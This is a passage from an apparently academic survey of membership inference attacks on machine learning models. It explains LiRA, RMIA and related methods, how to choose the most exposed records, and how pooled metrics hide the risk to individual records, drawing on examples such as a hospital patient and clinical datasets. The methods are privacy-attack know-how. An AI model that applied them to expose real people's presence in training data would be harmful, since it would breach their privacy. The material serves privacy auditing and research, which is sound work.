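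where $m_i$ is 1 if record $z_i$ is a member and 0 if not, $\ell$ is the loss, and the temperature $T$ sets how random training is. Parameters that fit the training set well are more likely, and the parameters matter in no other way.

Now fix the other training records and let $p(\theta)$ be the probability density of ending up at $\theta$ without the target record $z$. Including $z$ multiplies this by $e^{-\ell(\theta, z)/T}$ and divides it by a constant, so that the total is still 1. When the adversary compares the two cases, $p(\theta)$ cancels:

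$$\log\frac{\Pr(\theta \mid z \text{ in})}{\Pr(\theta \mid z \text{ out})} = \frac{\tau(z) - \ell(\theta, z)}{T}, \qquad \tau(z) = -T\log\int e^{-\ell(t,z)/T}\,p(t)\,dt.$$

The best attack depends on the model's parameters $\theta$ only through the loss on $z$. It checks whether that loss is below a threshold $\tau(z)$, which is roughly the loss that $z$ typically has under models that didn't train on it.

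The model's 71% for Vera corresponds to a loss of 0.34. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.60, which corresponds to 55%. If she was equally likely to be in the training set or not beforehand, the probability that she is a member is now 56% at $T = 1$ and 93% at $T = 0.1$. A higher $T$ means more random training, which protects her better.

The loss alone is not sufficient, because the adversary must also estimate the threshold. Sablayrolles and colleagues do this with reference models. The theorem therefore makes the parameters redundant for an adversary who already has the right auxiliary knowledge.

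Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, reject the assumption. It fits training in which the steps shrink towards zero and the developer adds carefully chosen random noise. Developers normally use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes a finite number of substantial steps, each computed from a small random batch of records. Suri and colleagues show that under SGD, the probability of reaching given parameters also depends on the slope of the loss, its curvature around the minimum, and the distance from the minimum.

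The best membership score then contains two important terms besides the loss. One measures how far the target record alone would push the parameters, and the other measures how well that push lines up with the push from the rest of the training data. Computing either term requires the parameters, so the paper concludes that query access isn't sufficient for an optimal attack.

They used the score to attack small networks and compared the results with those of a strong query-only attack that used 127 reference models. On shopping records, their attack found 13.7% of members at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 4.7% for the query-only attack, and its AUC was 0.70 compared with 0.64. It did slightly better than the query-only attack on pictures of clothes and slightly worse on handwritten digits.

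Their attack uses every other training record, though, and performs much worse without them. To check whether these records explained the gain, they also gave them to a query-only attack, which then reached an AUC of 0.74 on a smaller shopping dataset, against 0.79 for their own. The comparison isn't conclusive, because another query-only attack reached 0.77 without the records. The one they chose probably wasn't using them well.

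The theory assumes that leaving out the target record changes neither the curvature nor the minimum loss. Suri and colleagues expect this to hold as long as the record isn't a low-probability outlier, but the canaries used in targeted audits usually are outliers, so the theory may not apply to them.

Still, for models trained in the usual way, nobody has a valid proof that a black-box audit finds all the membership leakage, and on the shopping data it missed a good deal. If a company plans to publish the model's parameters, a black-box audit that finds no leakage isn't enough.

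### The likelihood-ratio attack

The query-only attack with 127 reference models was the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) of Carlini and colleagues. It is the main method for testing a single record, and most later attacks either simplify it or try to reduce the computation it needs.

It starts from a standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Among all tests with a given false-positive rate, the one that thresholds the likelihood ratio catches the most members. Ideally the ratio would be for the entire model, but nobody can compute the probability of an entire neural network. LiRA uses the model's confidence on the target record instead:

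1. Draw many datasets from the available data and train a reference model on each, adding the target record to half of the datasets.
2. Query every reference model with the target record. Convert its confidence $p$ in the correct label into the logit, $\phi(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$.
3. Fit a normal curve to the logits of the models that trained on the record, with mean $\mu_{in}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{in}$. Fit another to the rest, with $\mu_{out}$ and $\sigma_{out}$.
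4. Query the target model, convert its confidence into a logit $\phi_{obs}$, and divide the height of the first curve at that point by the height of the second:

$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\phi_{obs};\, \mu_{in}, \sigma_{in}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(\phi_{obs};\, \mu_{out}, \sigma_{out}^2)}.$$

Vera's twenty reference models gave her around 70% if they had trained on her test and 55% if they hadn't. As logits these are 0.85 and 0.20, and the target model's 71% is 0.90. If both curves have a standard deviation of 0.4, the likelihood ratio $\Lambda$ is about 4.5. With a prior probability of 50%, the probability that her test was used is 82%, which is suggestive but not strong enough for an insurer to rely on.

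The adversary takes the logit of each confidence because confidences can't go above 1, and for easy records they cluster just below it, so a normal curve fits them badly. The logit stretches both ends of the scale, which makes the distribution close to normal. The adversary can then use the fitted curve to extrapolate to false-positive rates too low to measure directly with the reference models. The attack of Ye and colleagues instead sets its threshold by the share of reference models with a lower loss, so with 100 models it can't aim for a false-positive rate below 1%.

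Carlini and colleagues measured how much each part of their attack contributes on CIFAR-10, at an FPR of 0.1%. A single loss threshold for all records found 0.0% of members. Setting a separate threshold for each record, halfway between its "in" and "out" means, raised this to 1.7%, and using logits raised it to 1.9%. Fitting normal curves raised it to 5.6%. Also querying mirrored and shifted copies of each picture raised it to 8.4%, because the model had trained on such copies. Average accuracy was 59% for the single threshold and 64% for the full attack, which greatly understates the difference between them.

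The claim that the loss is enough also needs qualifying. If the developers trained on altered copies of a picture, a query-only adversary can use extra queries to get information beyond the loss on the original.

### From two curves to one record's risk

The two curves also give the risk to a record before anyone attacks a particular model. Train one fresh model with the record and one without it. The record's AUC is the probability that the first has the higher logit. The difference between two independent normal values is itself normal, with mean $\mu_{in} - \mu_{out}$ and variance $\sigma_{in}^2 + \sigma_{out}^2$, so

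$$AUC = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_{in} - \mu_{out}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{in}^2 + \sigma_{out}^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(u)$ is the probability that a standard normal value is below $u$. Knolle and colleagues apply this formula to individual patients in their medical audit. The TPR at a chosen FPR follows in the same way. The threshold has to sit high enough that only that share of the "out" models exceed it:

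$$TPR = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_{in} - \mu_{out} - \sigma_{out}\,\Phi^{-1}(1 - FPR)}{\sigma_{in}}\right).$$

Take two records, A and B, with all variances equal to 1:

| | Record A | Record B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean logit with the record in training | 4 | 2.2 |
| Mean logit without it | 2 | 2 |
| The same means as confidences | 98% and 88% | 90% and 88% |
| AUC | $\Phi(2/\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.92$ | $\Phi(0.2/\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.56$ |
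| TPR at 1% FPR | $\Phi(2 - 2.33) \approx 37\%$ | $\Phi(0.2 - 2.33) \approx 1.7\%$ |

A model trained on neither record A nor record B is equally confident about both. Training on A changes the model's confidence in A a lot, while training on B hardly changes its confidence in B. An adversary who accepts a 1% false positive rate would therefore detect A in more than a third of the models trained on it, but would detect B in little more than 1%, the rate expected from guessing.

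These figures depend on estimates. With 100 "in" models and 100 "out" models, and scores with unit variance, the estimated difference between the two means has a standard error of about 0.14. A's gap of 2 is far too large to be chance, but B's gap of 0.2 could easily be. The TPR is less reliable than the AUC, because only about one in 100 "out" models lies above the 1% threshold. At an FPR of 0.1%, the TPR estimate depends entirely on the normal curve being accurate where the auditor has probably seen no models.

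### Training before or after the target is known

In the form above, the adversary has to know the target before training the reference models, since half of them must include it. Carlini and colleagues call this the online attack. Their offline version trains only models without the target record, possibly long in advance, and measures how unusual the target model's logit would be for a non-member:

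$$\Lambda = 1 - \Pr[Z > \phi_{obs}], \quad Z \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_{out}, \sigma_{out}^2).$$

Vera's score would be 0.96, because only 4% of models that hadn't trained on her test would be so confident about it.

If the target model has a logit of 4 on both record A and record B, the offline attack scores both 0.98, because their "out" curves are identical. The online attack also uses the "in" curves. Under this attack, that logit is 7.4 times as likely if A was in the training data as if it wasn't, but only 1.5 times as likely for B, for which a logit of 4 is unusual either way.

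Carlini and colleagues report that offline LiRA's TPR is at most a fifth lower than online LiRA's at an FPR of 0.1%. Others have not matched this result. Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, ran the original code on CIFAR-10 and got an AUC of 0.55 offline, against 0.72 online. A low score from offline LiRA is therefore poor evidence that a model is private.

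Several recent papers call the online attack unrealistic because it needs new models for every batch of targets. *Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks*, which uses the terms "adaptive" for online and "non-adaptive" for offline, describes the offline attacker as someone who answers a stream of membership questions without retraining. The criticism is weaker in the targeted game, where the record is chosen first and there may be only one. Carlini and colleagues needed six minutes to train a CIFAR-10 model and found little benefit beyond 64 reference models, so an attack on one picture takes about six and a half hours of training. Auditors who test many records can reduce the training per record by using the same models for several records, as Yang and colleagues did. But if a model takes a month to train, even two reference models may be impractical.

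### Getting by with fewer reference models

LiRA performs poorly with few reference models because two or three points are too few to fit two normal curves. With fewer than 64 models, Carlini and colleagues get better results by estimating the means separately for each record but the spread only once for all records.

Zarifzadeh and colleagues avoid fitting curves. Their attack, RMIA, asks whether the target model's confidence in a record has risen more than its confidence in other people's records. For the target record $x$ and a random record $z$ from the population, it computes

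$$LR(x, z) = \frac{\Pr(x \mid \theta)/\Pr(x)}{\Pr(z \mid \theta)/\Pr(z)},$$

where $\Pr(x \mid \theta)$ is the target model's confidence in the correct label of $x$, and $\Pr(x)$ is the average confidence of the reference models. The score is the share of random records $z$ for which this ratio is at least some threshold $\gamma$.

The twenty reference models give Vera's record an average confidence of 62.5%, and the target model gives it 71%, which is 1.14 times as high. For another patient, the target model gives 80% and the reference models average 79%, a ratio of 1.01. Vera's ratio is larger, so with $\gamma = 1$ she beats that patient. If she beats 97 out of 100 patients known not to be members, her score is 0.97, and calling everyone with at least this score a member should wrongly flag about 3% of non-members.

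The AUCs on CIFAR-10 show how differently the attacks depend on the number of reference models:

| Reference models | LiRA, offline | LiRA, online | RMIA, offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | not possible | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 127 offline, 254 online | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

RMIA comes close to its best AUC with a single reference model, though its TPR at very low false-positive rates keeps growing with more. With 254 reference models, the online versions of LiRA and RMIA have practically the same AUC, but on CIFAR-10 RMIA identifies 3.2% of members with zero false positives, compared with 2.0% for LiRA.

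RMIA's 3% is a false-positive rate across the population. A targeted attack depends on the rate for Vera, which may be quite different because her confidence might vary widely between models, whether or not they trained on her test. LiRA's "out" curve can show this variation because it describes Vera alone, but a single reference model can't. RMIA is a good choice for ranking many people with little compute, and LiRA with a decent number of models is better for a statement about one person.

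*Imitative Membership Inference Attack*, by Du, Chen and colleagues, addresses a different weakness, which is that reference models are normally trained without using the target model, so their outputs vary a great deal and the two curves overlap. Du and colleagues train ten "out" models to imitate the target model's outputs on records that were probably not in its training data, with extra weight on the correct label and the highest-scoring wrong label. In the online version, they continue training these models on data that include the target record to get the "in" models. They then check which group's average logit is closer to the target model's.

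On CIFAR-10 this took seven hours on one graphics processor, compared with about six days for LiRA with 256 models. At an FPR of 0.1%, it found 3.6% of members, compared with 2.6% for LiRA. Carlini and colleagues had reported 8.4% for LiRA, so figures from different papers are hard to compare even when the dataset and FPR are the same. The adversary also has to query the target model on every record used for imitation, so the attack is much more sensitive to a query cap than LiRA, which can work with one query.

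*Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks* describes two other ways to get more from reference models. The proxy attack, for offline adversaries, estimates the missing "in" curve from similar records that the reference models did train on. The cascading attack, for online adversaries, first finds records that are almost certainly members, then trains new reference models with those records included and uses the new models to judge the rest. On a dataset of handwritten digits, this raised LiRA's TPR at an FPR of 0.001% more than fivefold.

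In a targeted attack, cascading blurs a distinction between threat models because the adversary learns part of the rest of the dataset from the model itself. The method only works for someone who already holds a pool of likely members, so an insurer with only Vera's file can't use it.

### When the reference data don't match

All of these attacks use outside data, which may share no records with the target model's training set or may come from a different source. Carlini and colleagues found that overlap did not matter, since they got the same results when their reference models and the target model had no training records in common. Data from a different source lowered the TPR at low false-positive rates but raised the AUC, and they couldn't explain the increase.

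Most errors in the guessed training recipe, such as using a related network or a different optimisation method, also made little difference to the attack. Against a publicly available CIFAR-10 model, the TPR at a 0.1% FPR fell from 5% to 4% when the reference models had a similar but not identical architecture. Correctly guessing the data augmentation the developers had used mattered most.

Having no data at all from a class is much worse for the attacker. *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (Thaker, Kale and colleagues, 2026) considers auditors who check whether somebody trained a model on child sexual abuse material, and who can't legally collect examples to train reference models on. In the hospital example, the model would name the type of cancer, and the attacker would have no data on patients with Vera's type. Reference models that have never seen a class give it practically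 no probability, so any confidence the target model shows in that class looks like evidence of membership, and non-members trigger false alarms.

Thaker and colleagues removed each of the 20 broad classes of CIFAR-100 in turn from the attacker's data. At a 1% false positive rate, offline LiRA with 16 reference models found on average 1.4% of the members in the missing class, close to the 1% expected from guessing. RMIA often did worse.

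Quantile regression, an older method, performed better. The auditor queries the target model on non-members and trains one small model to predict, from a record's features, the score that only 1% of non-members like it would exceed. If a target record's score is above its predicted limit, the auditor labels it a member. The small model doesn't have to perform the target model's task, so what it learns about hard and easy pictures can apply to a class it has never seen. The method found 3.8% of members on average, nearly three times as many as LiRA, but an auditor testing one particular member picture would still miss it about 96% of the time.

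## Which records give the most away

An adversary who can choose any record should pick the one whose presence changes the model's answers most. This is usually a record with few others like it, which is also why unusual records make good canaries. If 400 other patients have blood values close to Vera's, the model learns what to predict for her from them, and adding her test makes little difference.

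### Why accurate models memorise rare records

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, turned this into a measurable quantity. For a training algorithm $A$, a dataset $S$ and a record $i$ with features $x_i$ and label $y_i$, the memorisation score is

$$\text{mem}(A, S, i) = \Pr_{h \sim A(S)}[h(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr_{h \sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i) = y_i],$$

where $h$ is the trained model and $S^{\setminus i}$ is the dataset without record $i$. Suppose the hospital trains many times, and the model predicts Vera's outcome correctly in 90% of the runs that include her and 30% of those that don't. Her score is 0.6. Feldman counts a label as memorised if its score is above some fixed value, such as 0.5.

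The memorisation score is also the advantage of the gap attack against this record, with the rest of the dataset fixed. For Vera, that attack has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%. The best adversary does at least as well, and sometimes far better. Record A in the previous section has a score of only about 0.02, because the model almost always classifies it correctly whether or not the record was in the training data. An adversary who sees the model's confidences can still reach an advantage of 0.68 against that record.

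Feldman argues that preventing a model from memorising rare records makes it less accurate. Each class in a dataset is a mixture of subpopulations, as "bird" covers many species in many poses. In image and text data a few subpopulations are common and a great many are rare, so a dataset of $n$ records will contain many subpopulations exactly once. Some of these lone records are flukes, and memorising them doesn't improve accuracy. Others are the only example of a group that makes up about $1/n$ of the population, and memorising them improves predictions for the whole group. The training algorithm can't distinguish the two from a single example, so to do well on the small groups it has to memorise the flukes too.

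In Feldman's numerical example, 50,000 samples come from 50,000 possible kinds, and the $i$-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the samples are the only one of their kind. With ten classes, the best achievable error rate is around 15%, and an algorithm that doesn't fit these samples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

The argument assumes that the algorithm can't predict a rare group well without having seen a member of it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes later information-theoretic results that support Feldman, but says it is unclear how closely their settings resemble typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples also helps a model handle new combinations of rare features. If this is right,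 an auditor should expect to find some exposed records in most models that are accurate and were trained without differential privacy.

### An exact result for averages

Feldman's theory explains why rare records are at risk but gives no formula for one person's risk. Neural networks are too complicated for an exact formula, but averages are simple enough. *Some Targets Are Harder to Identify than Others* (Azize and Basu, 2025) works out the best possible attack when the hospital publishes only the average of each column in its data, much as the genetic studies published pooled frequencies.

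The answer depends on the record's Mahalanobis distance from the population, which measures how far out the record is in units of the ordinary variation in each column. If column $j$ has mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$, and the $d$ columns are independent, the distance is

$$D(z) = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{d} \frac{(z_j - \mu_j)^2}{\sigma_j^2}}.$$

Suppose haemoglobin averages 14 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the white cell count averages 7 with a standard deviation of 2. A patient with a haemoglobin of 17 and a white cell count of 13 is two standard deviations above average on the first and three on the second, so $D = \sqrt{4 + 9} \approx 3.6$.

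For an average over $n$ people, the leakage score is $m = D(z)^2/n$. In the limit of many records and many columns, the best adversary has

$$Adv = 2\,\Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{m}}{2}\right) - 1, \qquad TPR = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(FPR) + \sqrt{m}\right).$$

Adding the record shifts the average of column $j$ by about $(z_j - \mu_j)/n$, and that average already varies by about $\sigma_j/\sqrt{n}$ from one dataset to another. The quantity $m$ is the sum over all columns of the squared ratio of the shift to this variation, so $\sqrt{m}$ is the gap between the "in" and "out" curves, measured in standard deviations.

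Suppose the hospital publishes the average levels of 1,000 blood proteins over 1,000 patients:

| Patient's distance from the mean on every protein | $m$ | Best advantage | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a standard deviation | 0.25 | 0.20 | 3.4% |
| One standard deviation | 1 | 0.38 | 9.2% |
| Two standard deviations | 4 | 0.68 | 37% |

The middle row is about typical, since $D^2$ averages $d$ over the population. The patient with 17 and 13 is a clear outlier, but if the hospital published only those two averages over 1,000 people, the attacker's advantage against that patient would be roughly 0.05. Being unusual matters much more when the release covers many columns.

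The formula also shows how two defences reduce $m$. Adding noise to the averages increases the $\sigma_j^2$ in the denominators, so noise equivalent to doubling every column's variance halves $m$. Averaging over a random half of the patients also halves $m$.

All this holds for averages of independent columns, but real blood proteins are correlated. Azize and Basu offer an analogy for trained models. Each step of differentially private training publishes a noisy average of the individual records' gradients, so an auditor with white-box access should pick canaries whose gradients are far from the average. A black-box adversary doesn't see the gradients and has to guess from the records which gradients will be unusual.

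### Choosing targets before the attack

Distance between raw records can be a poor guide to that. A handwritten 7 may differ from every other 7 in many pixels and still have a perfectly ordinary outline, which is what the network uses. Long, Bindschaedler and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models*, therefore look for records that appear unusual to reference models:

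1. Train reference models on data from the same population.
2. Run each candidate record through all of them, and string together the last layer's outputs, just before the models turn these into probabilities.
3. Call two records neighbours if their strings are closer than a cut-off $\delta$.
4. Count the candidate's neighbours in the reference data and scale the count to the size of the target model's training set. Keep the candidate if the expected number of neighbours is below 0.1.

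In the three main experiments, the reference data were only about three to five times as large as a training set, so a record with even one neighbour was excluded. An adversary can select the records in advance, without querying the target model.

For each dataset, Long and colleagues trained 100 target models and included each candidate record in the training data of exactly 50. They called a chosen record a member when a model's loss on it was so low that fewer than 1% of models trained without the record should match that loss. Precision in the table is the share of these calls that were correct.

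| Dataset | Records chosen | Precision | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 of 20,000 | 93.4% | 73.9% | 5.3% |
| Breast tissue samples | 5 of 200 | 88.9% | 3.2% | 0.4% |
| US census | 13 of 20,000 | 73.9% | 5.2% | 1.8% |

The models were at most about one percentage point more accurate on their training data than on new data, so a developer checking only for overfitting would have found no problem. The attack by Shokri and colleagues had a precision below 70% on the same models and records. The result for the digits is solid, but the cancer figure is based on only nine records that the targeted attack identified as members, eight of them correctly, and it missed almost all the members.

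The choice of which records to test matters even more for synthetic data, where the attacker sees an artificial table generated from real records and tries to tell whether a particular person's record was among them. The best attacks train thousands of generators per target, which took 1.5 to 6 hours per record in *Achilles' Heels* (Meeus, Guépin and colleagues, 2023). At that rate, testing everyone in a table of 1,000 people would take up to 250 days of computing, so auditors test only a handful, and which ones they choose largely determines the result.

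Meeus and colleagues score each record by its average distance to its five nearest neighbours in the real data and attack the ten with the highest scores. They compared this with three other ways of choosing ten. The figures are average AUCs for two generators, Synthpop and BayNet:

| How the ten records were chosen | UK census, Synthpop | UK census, BayNet | US census, Synthpop | US census, BayNet |
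|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| One rare or extreme value | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Least likely combination, treating columns as independent | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Farthest from nearest neighbours | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

With BayNet on the UK census, an auditor who picked people at random would conclude that the generator leaks almost nothing. Under the same generator, the distance rule picks people on whom the attack reaches an AUC of 0.86. The rule's lead in the last column is too small to mean much with ten records. Using anywhere from 1 to 50 neighbours gave similar results.

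Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025), in *The DCR Delusion*, again used BayNet but, unlike the others, attacked all 1,000 records of a US census sample. The distance rule beat random picking, but its 100 choices missed many exposed records. In the full sample, 54 records had an AUC of at least 0.8 and 200 had at least 0.6, so a list of 100 could include at most half of the 200.

The attack on the study's most exposed record, found with a different generator, had an AUC of 0.94. The record belonged to the only person in the data whose native country was "Holland-Netherlands". When that person was in the training data, 92% of the synthetic tables contained the value, and otherwise none did, so an attacker could search the table for "Holland". All of these tables still passed a check that many companies use to detect synthetic records suspiciously close to real ones, because the artificial people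 from Holland differed from the real one in most other columns.

### Clues in the training log

Unlike an outsider, a developer has a log of how training went. In *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods* (2024), Pollock, Shilov and colleagues save the loss on every training record after each pass through the data. An ordinary picture of a frog reaches a low loss early. An oddly coloured frog keeps a high loss for a long time, then drops to nearly zero once the network has memorised it. Because both end with about the same loss, Pollock and colleagues score each record by the spread between the upper and lower quartiles of its losses during training.

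They tested the score on a CIFAR-10 model with 25,000 training pictures. LiRA with 256 reference models confidently identified 2,435 of these as members, at an FPR of 0.1%. Of the 250 pictures with the highest loss spread, 92% were among those 2,435, compared with 21% of the 250 with the highest final loss. Saving the losses added at most about 20% to training time. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) also needs no extra models. It estimates how a record's loss would change if the developer left the record out, using the record's geometric position among the data and the model's error on it. Its rankings match those of attacks that use reference models.

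These methods are useful for choosing which records to test. The spread score only ranks records, and Pollock and colleagues know of no principled threshold above which a record counts as exposed. They also define "vulnerable" by what LiRA found in a single trained model, whereas the fixed-record game tests whether a picture would be exposed again after retraining.

### Exposure is not a property of the record alone

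How vulnerable a record is depends on the attack as well as the record. Long and colleagues found a census record that their attack never detected at its usual strictness when they queried the record itself. When they instead queried 15 other records whose predictions shifted if the census record was in the training data, they detected it in 14% of the models trained on it, with no false alarms. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Pollock and colleagues, LiRA missed about 7% of the pictures that at least one of three strong attacks identified.

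Exposure also depends on how long the model is trained. When Long and colleagues trained their digit models for a tenth as long, accuracy on new digits fell only from 98% to 96%, but the attack's true-positive rate on records chosen by the same rule fell from 74% to 6%.

Exposure also depends on the other people in the data, which is why Guépin and colleagues keep the dataset fixed. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when a developer deletes the most exposed records to protect people. They trained 200,000 CIFAR-10 models on random halves of the data, ranked all 50,000 pictures by how often LiRA guessed their membership correctly, deleted the top 5,000 and trained again. Before the deletion, the attack found 1.5% of members at an FPR of 0.01%. If the remaining pictures had kept their old risk, the figure would have fallen to 0.1%. It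 fell only to 0.6%, because pictures that had been fairly safe became exposed, which they called the onion effect.

Control experiments ruled out several simpler explanations. Deleting 5,000 random pictures changed almost nothing, so the smaller dataset wasn't the cause. Freed-up capacity to memorise wasn't the cause either, because the remaining pictures stayed just as exposed when 5,000 randomly labelled pictures from another dataset replaced the originally deleted ones.

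The effect is mostly local. For ten pictures in the second layer, deleting all 5,000 pictures in the first layer raised the attack's average advantage from 0.42 to 0.80. Deleting only the 25 pictures that most affected each one produced more than half of that increase. A few unusual pictures of the same kind had been making each other harder to detect. Some pictures had near-duplicates, and removing one or two of these raised the advantage by 42 percentage points on average. For ten pictures that started out practically safe, the advantage rose only from 0.02 to 0.14.

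Azize and Basu use the Mahalanobis distance to explain the effect of deleting outliers. Deletion shrinks the standard deviations, so everyone who remains is more standard deviations from the mean. If a hospital deletes its most extreme patients and the standard deviation of the white cell count falls from 2 to 1.5, a patient four units above the mean goes from 2 standard deviations out to 2.7, although their own count hasn't changed.

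An audit of Vera's risk can therefore go out of date even if her record doesn't change. If the three patients most like her withdraw their consent, and the hospital removes their records and retrains the model, she may become easy to detect. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker could exploit this by getting selected records deleted. Entering Vera's test twice would also make her easier to detect, because both copies would be added or removed together. An identical record from another patient wouldn't have this effect.

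### Picking the worst record afterwards

An auditor can also attack everyone and report the person with the highest score, instead of choosing targets from their features, from reference models or from a training log. That score is usually too high because it is the maximum of many noisy measurements.

Suppose the hospital's model leaks nothing about anybody, and the auditor estimates an AUC for each of 1,000 patients from 100 models trained with the patient and 100 trained without. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.04 around the true value of 0.5. The highest of the 1,000 estimates will typically be about 0.63, and the auditor will wrongly report that patient as exposed. Yao and colleagues used 1,000 models per record, for which the same calculation gives a highest estimate of about 0.56, so chance can't explain the 200 records they found with an AUC of 0.6 or more.

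As with score thresholds, auditors can avoid this bias by finding the worst record with some of the models and measuring its risk on others. Carlini and colleagues checked their ranking in a similar way, computing it separately from two sets of 100,000 models. The two rankings shared 4,974 of their 5,000 most exposed pictures. The bias is negligible with that many models, but few auditors can train so many.

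The selection rule can introduce the same bias. Long and colleagues used a different cut-off $\delta$ for each dataset, and their main precision figures for the census and cancer data are the highest they tabulate for any setting. If they chose those cut-offs after seeing the results, the figures are somewhat inflated, even though the rule does not use the target model.

Choosing records in advance has the opposite fault, because the selection rule may miss the most exposed people. The average over the chosen records is then a fair estimate for those records but too low for the worst case. An auditor who tested ten random people from Yao and colleagues' census sample would miss all 54 of the most exposed records 57% of the time.

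## Average results and the risk to a chosen record

Testing everyone in a dataset avoids missing the most exposed people, but averaging the results can still hide them. Carlini and colleagues show this with two imaginary attacks. Attack A is certain about 0.1% of people and guesses at random about the rest. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time about anybody. On 10,000 people, Attack A gets its 10 certain cases right plus half of the other 9,990, which makes 5,005. Attack B also gets 5,005 right, so the two attacks have the same accuracy even though Attack A exposes ten people and Attack B is useless.

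The AUC also obscures the risk to those ten people. Carlini and colleagues report an AUC of about 0.51 for Attack A, but calculating it from the definition gives 0.5005, which supports their point more strongly.

"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" describes an attack on a CIFAR-10 model that classified 92% of new pictures correctly. The attack calls every picture with a low loss a member, and it was right 60% of the time. Among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, where the evidence for membership should be strongest, it was right only 48% of the time. Among the 1% with the highest loss, which it called non-members, it was always right. The attack could identify some pictures that weren't in the training data, but it could not confidently identify any members.

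These figures all measure aggregate risk, the attack's success pooled over all the records in a dataset. An insurer interested in Vera needs to know the record-level risk, the attack's success against one fixed record, measured over many trained models.

### Low false-positive rates still pool people

Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the TPR at a very low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%. This measure distinguishes the two imaginary attacks. At an FPR of 0.01%, Attack A finds about 0.11% of members, eleven times as many as guessing would, while Attack B does hardly better than guessing. The measure also leaves out the part of the curve where the FPR is above 50%, which makes up more than half of the AUC even though no practical attacker would accept so many false positives.

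Most later papers report this measure, but it still pools results across people and models. A TPR of 4% could mean that the attack finds everybody in 4% of models, or that it finds the same 4% of people every time. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, trained 20,000 CIFAR-10 models and found that, at an FPR of 0.1%, the pooled TPR was 4% but the TPR for the most exposed picture was 99.9%. They also illustrate the problem with an absurd "name and shame" defence, which publishes one person's record and protects everyone else perfectly. With 25,000 people in the training set, the published record adds 0.004 percentage points to the pooled TPR.

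Pooling also distorts the FPR. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, point out that one score threshold for everybody produces a different FPR for each record. Take records A and B from the earlier example, where training on the record raises the logit by 2 standard deviations for A and by 0.2 for B. Suppose that half of a dataset is like A and half like B, and the auditor sets a threshold on LiRA's likelihood ratio that gives a pooled FPR of 1%:

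| | Records like A | Records like B | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR with one threshold for all | 2% | 0% | 1% |
| TPR with one threshold for all | 48% | 0% | 24% |
| TPR with the FPR at 1% for each record | 37% | 1.7% | 19% |

The pooled FPR of 1% is not the true FPR for either kind of record, and the pooled TPR is higher than the average of the record-level TPRs. Jälkö and colleagues warn that pooling can change which of two training methods looks more private. Offline LiRA avoids this problem because its score estimates the share of "out" models whose logit for a record is lower than the target model's. A threshold of 0.99 therefore gives every record an FPR of 1%, as long as the normal distributions fit the "out" models' logits.

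### An audit of seven clinical datasets

Knolle and colleagues measured record-level risk on medical data that real models could plausibly train on:

| Dataset | Records | Patients | What the models predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 224,313 chest X-rays | 64,539 | 14 chest conditions |
| MIMIC-CXR | 377,110 chest X-rays | 65,379 | 14 chest conditions |
| EMBED | 360,159 mammograms | 19,429 | Breast density |
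| FairVision | 28,542 eye scans | 28,542 | Eye disease |
| Fitzpatrick 17k | 16,523 skin images | Unknown | Benign, malignant or no tumour |
| PTB-XL | 21,799 electrocardiograms | 18,869 | Heart conditions |
| MIMIC-IV-ED | 418,007 emergency department records | 201,213 | Admission to hospital |

For each dataset, they trained 200 models on random halves of the patients and calculated every record's AUC from its "in" and "out" curves. They then gave each patient the highest AUC among that patient's records, since identifying one record as a member reveals that the patient is in the data.

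Their choice to draw patients at random, rather than individual records, affects the measured risk. If Vera had five X-rays and the auditor drew X-rays, 15 out of 16 models trained without a given X-ray would still have trained on at least one of the other four, so the effect of adding the fifth would look small. Knolle and colleagues first drew individual records and found that this underestimated the risk for patients with several similar records.

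The main models were small, with about 1.5 million parameters. To avoid overfitting, the developers randomly altered the training images and kept the version of each model that did best on new data. The models' diagnostic performance was within a few percentage points of published results, so careless training doesn't explain the leaks found in them.

In all seven datasets, a small group of patients was highly vulnerable, and the attack succeeded almost perfectly against some of them. The pooled results were still close to random guessing, even at an FPR of 0.01%, as expected from the arithmetic of Attack A. If one patient in 1,000 has an AUC of 1 and everyone else has 0.5, the average AUC is 0.5005.

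Knolle and colleagues conclude that audits should report risk for each patient, or for each record if the data don't identify patients. They plot the share of patients whose AUC is at or above each value. A single worst-case figure wouldn't show how many patients are exposed, and an average wouldn't show that any patient is exposed.

### What 200 models can resolve

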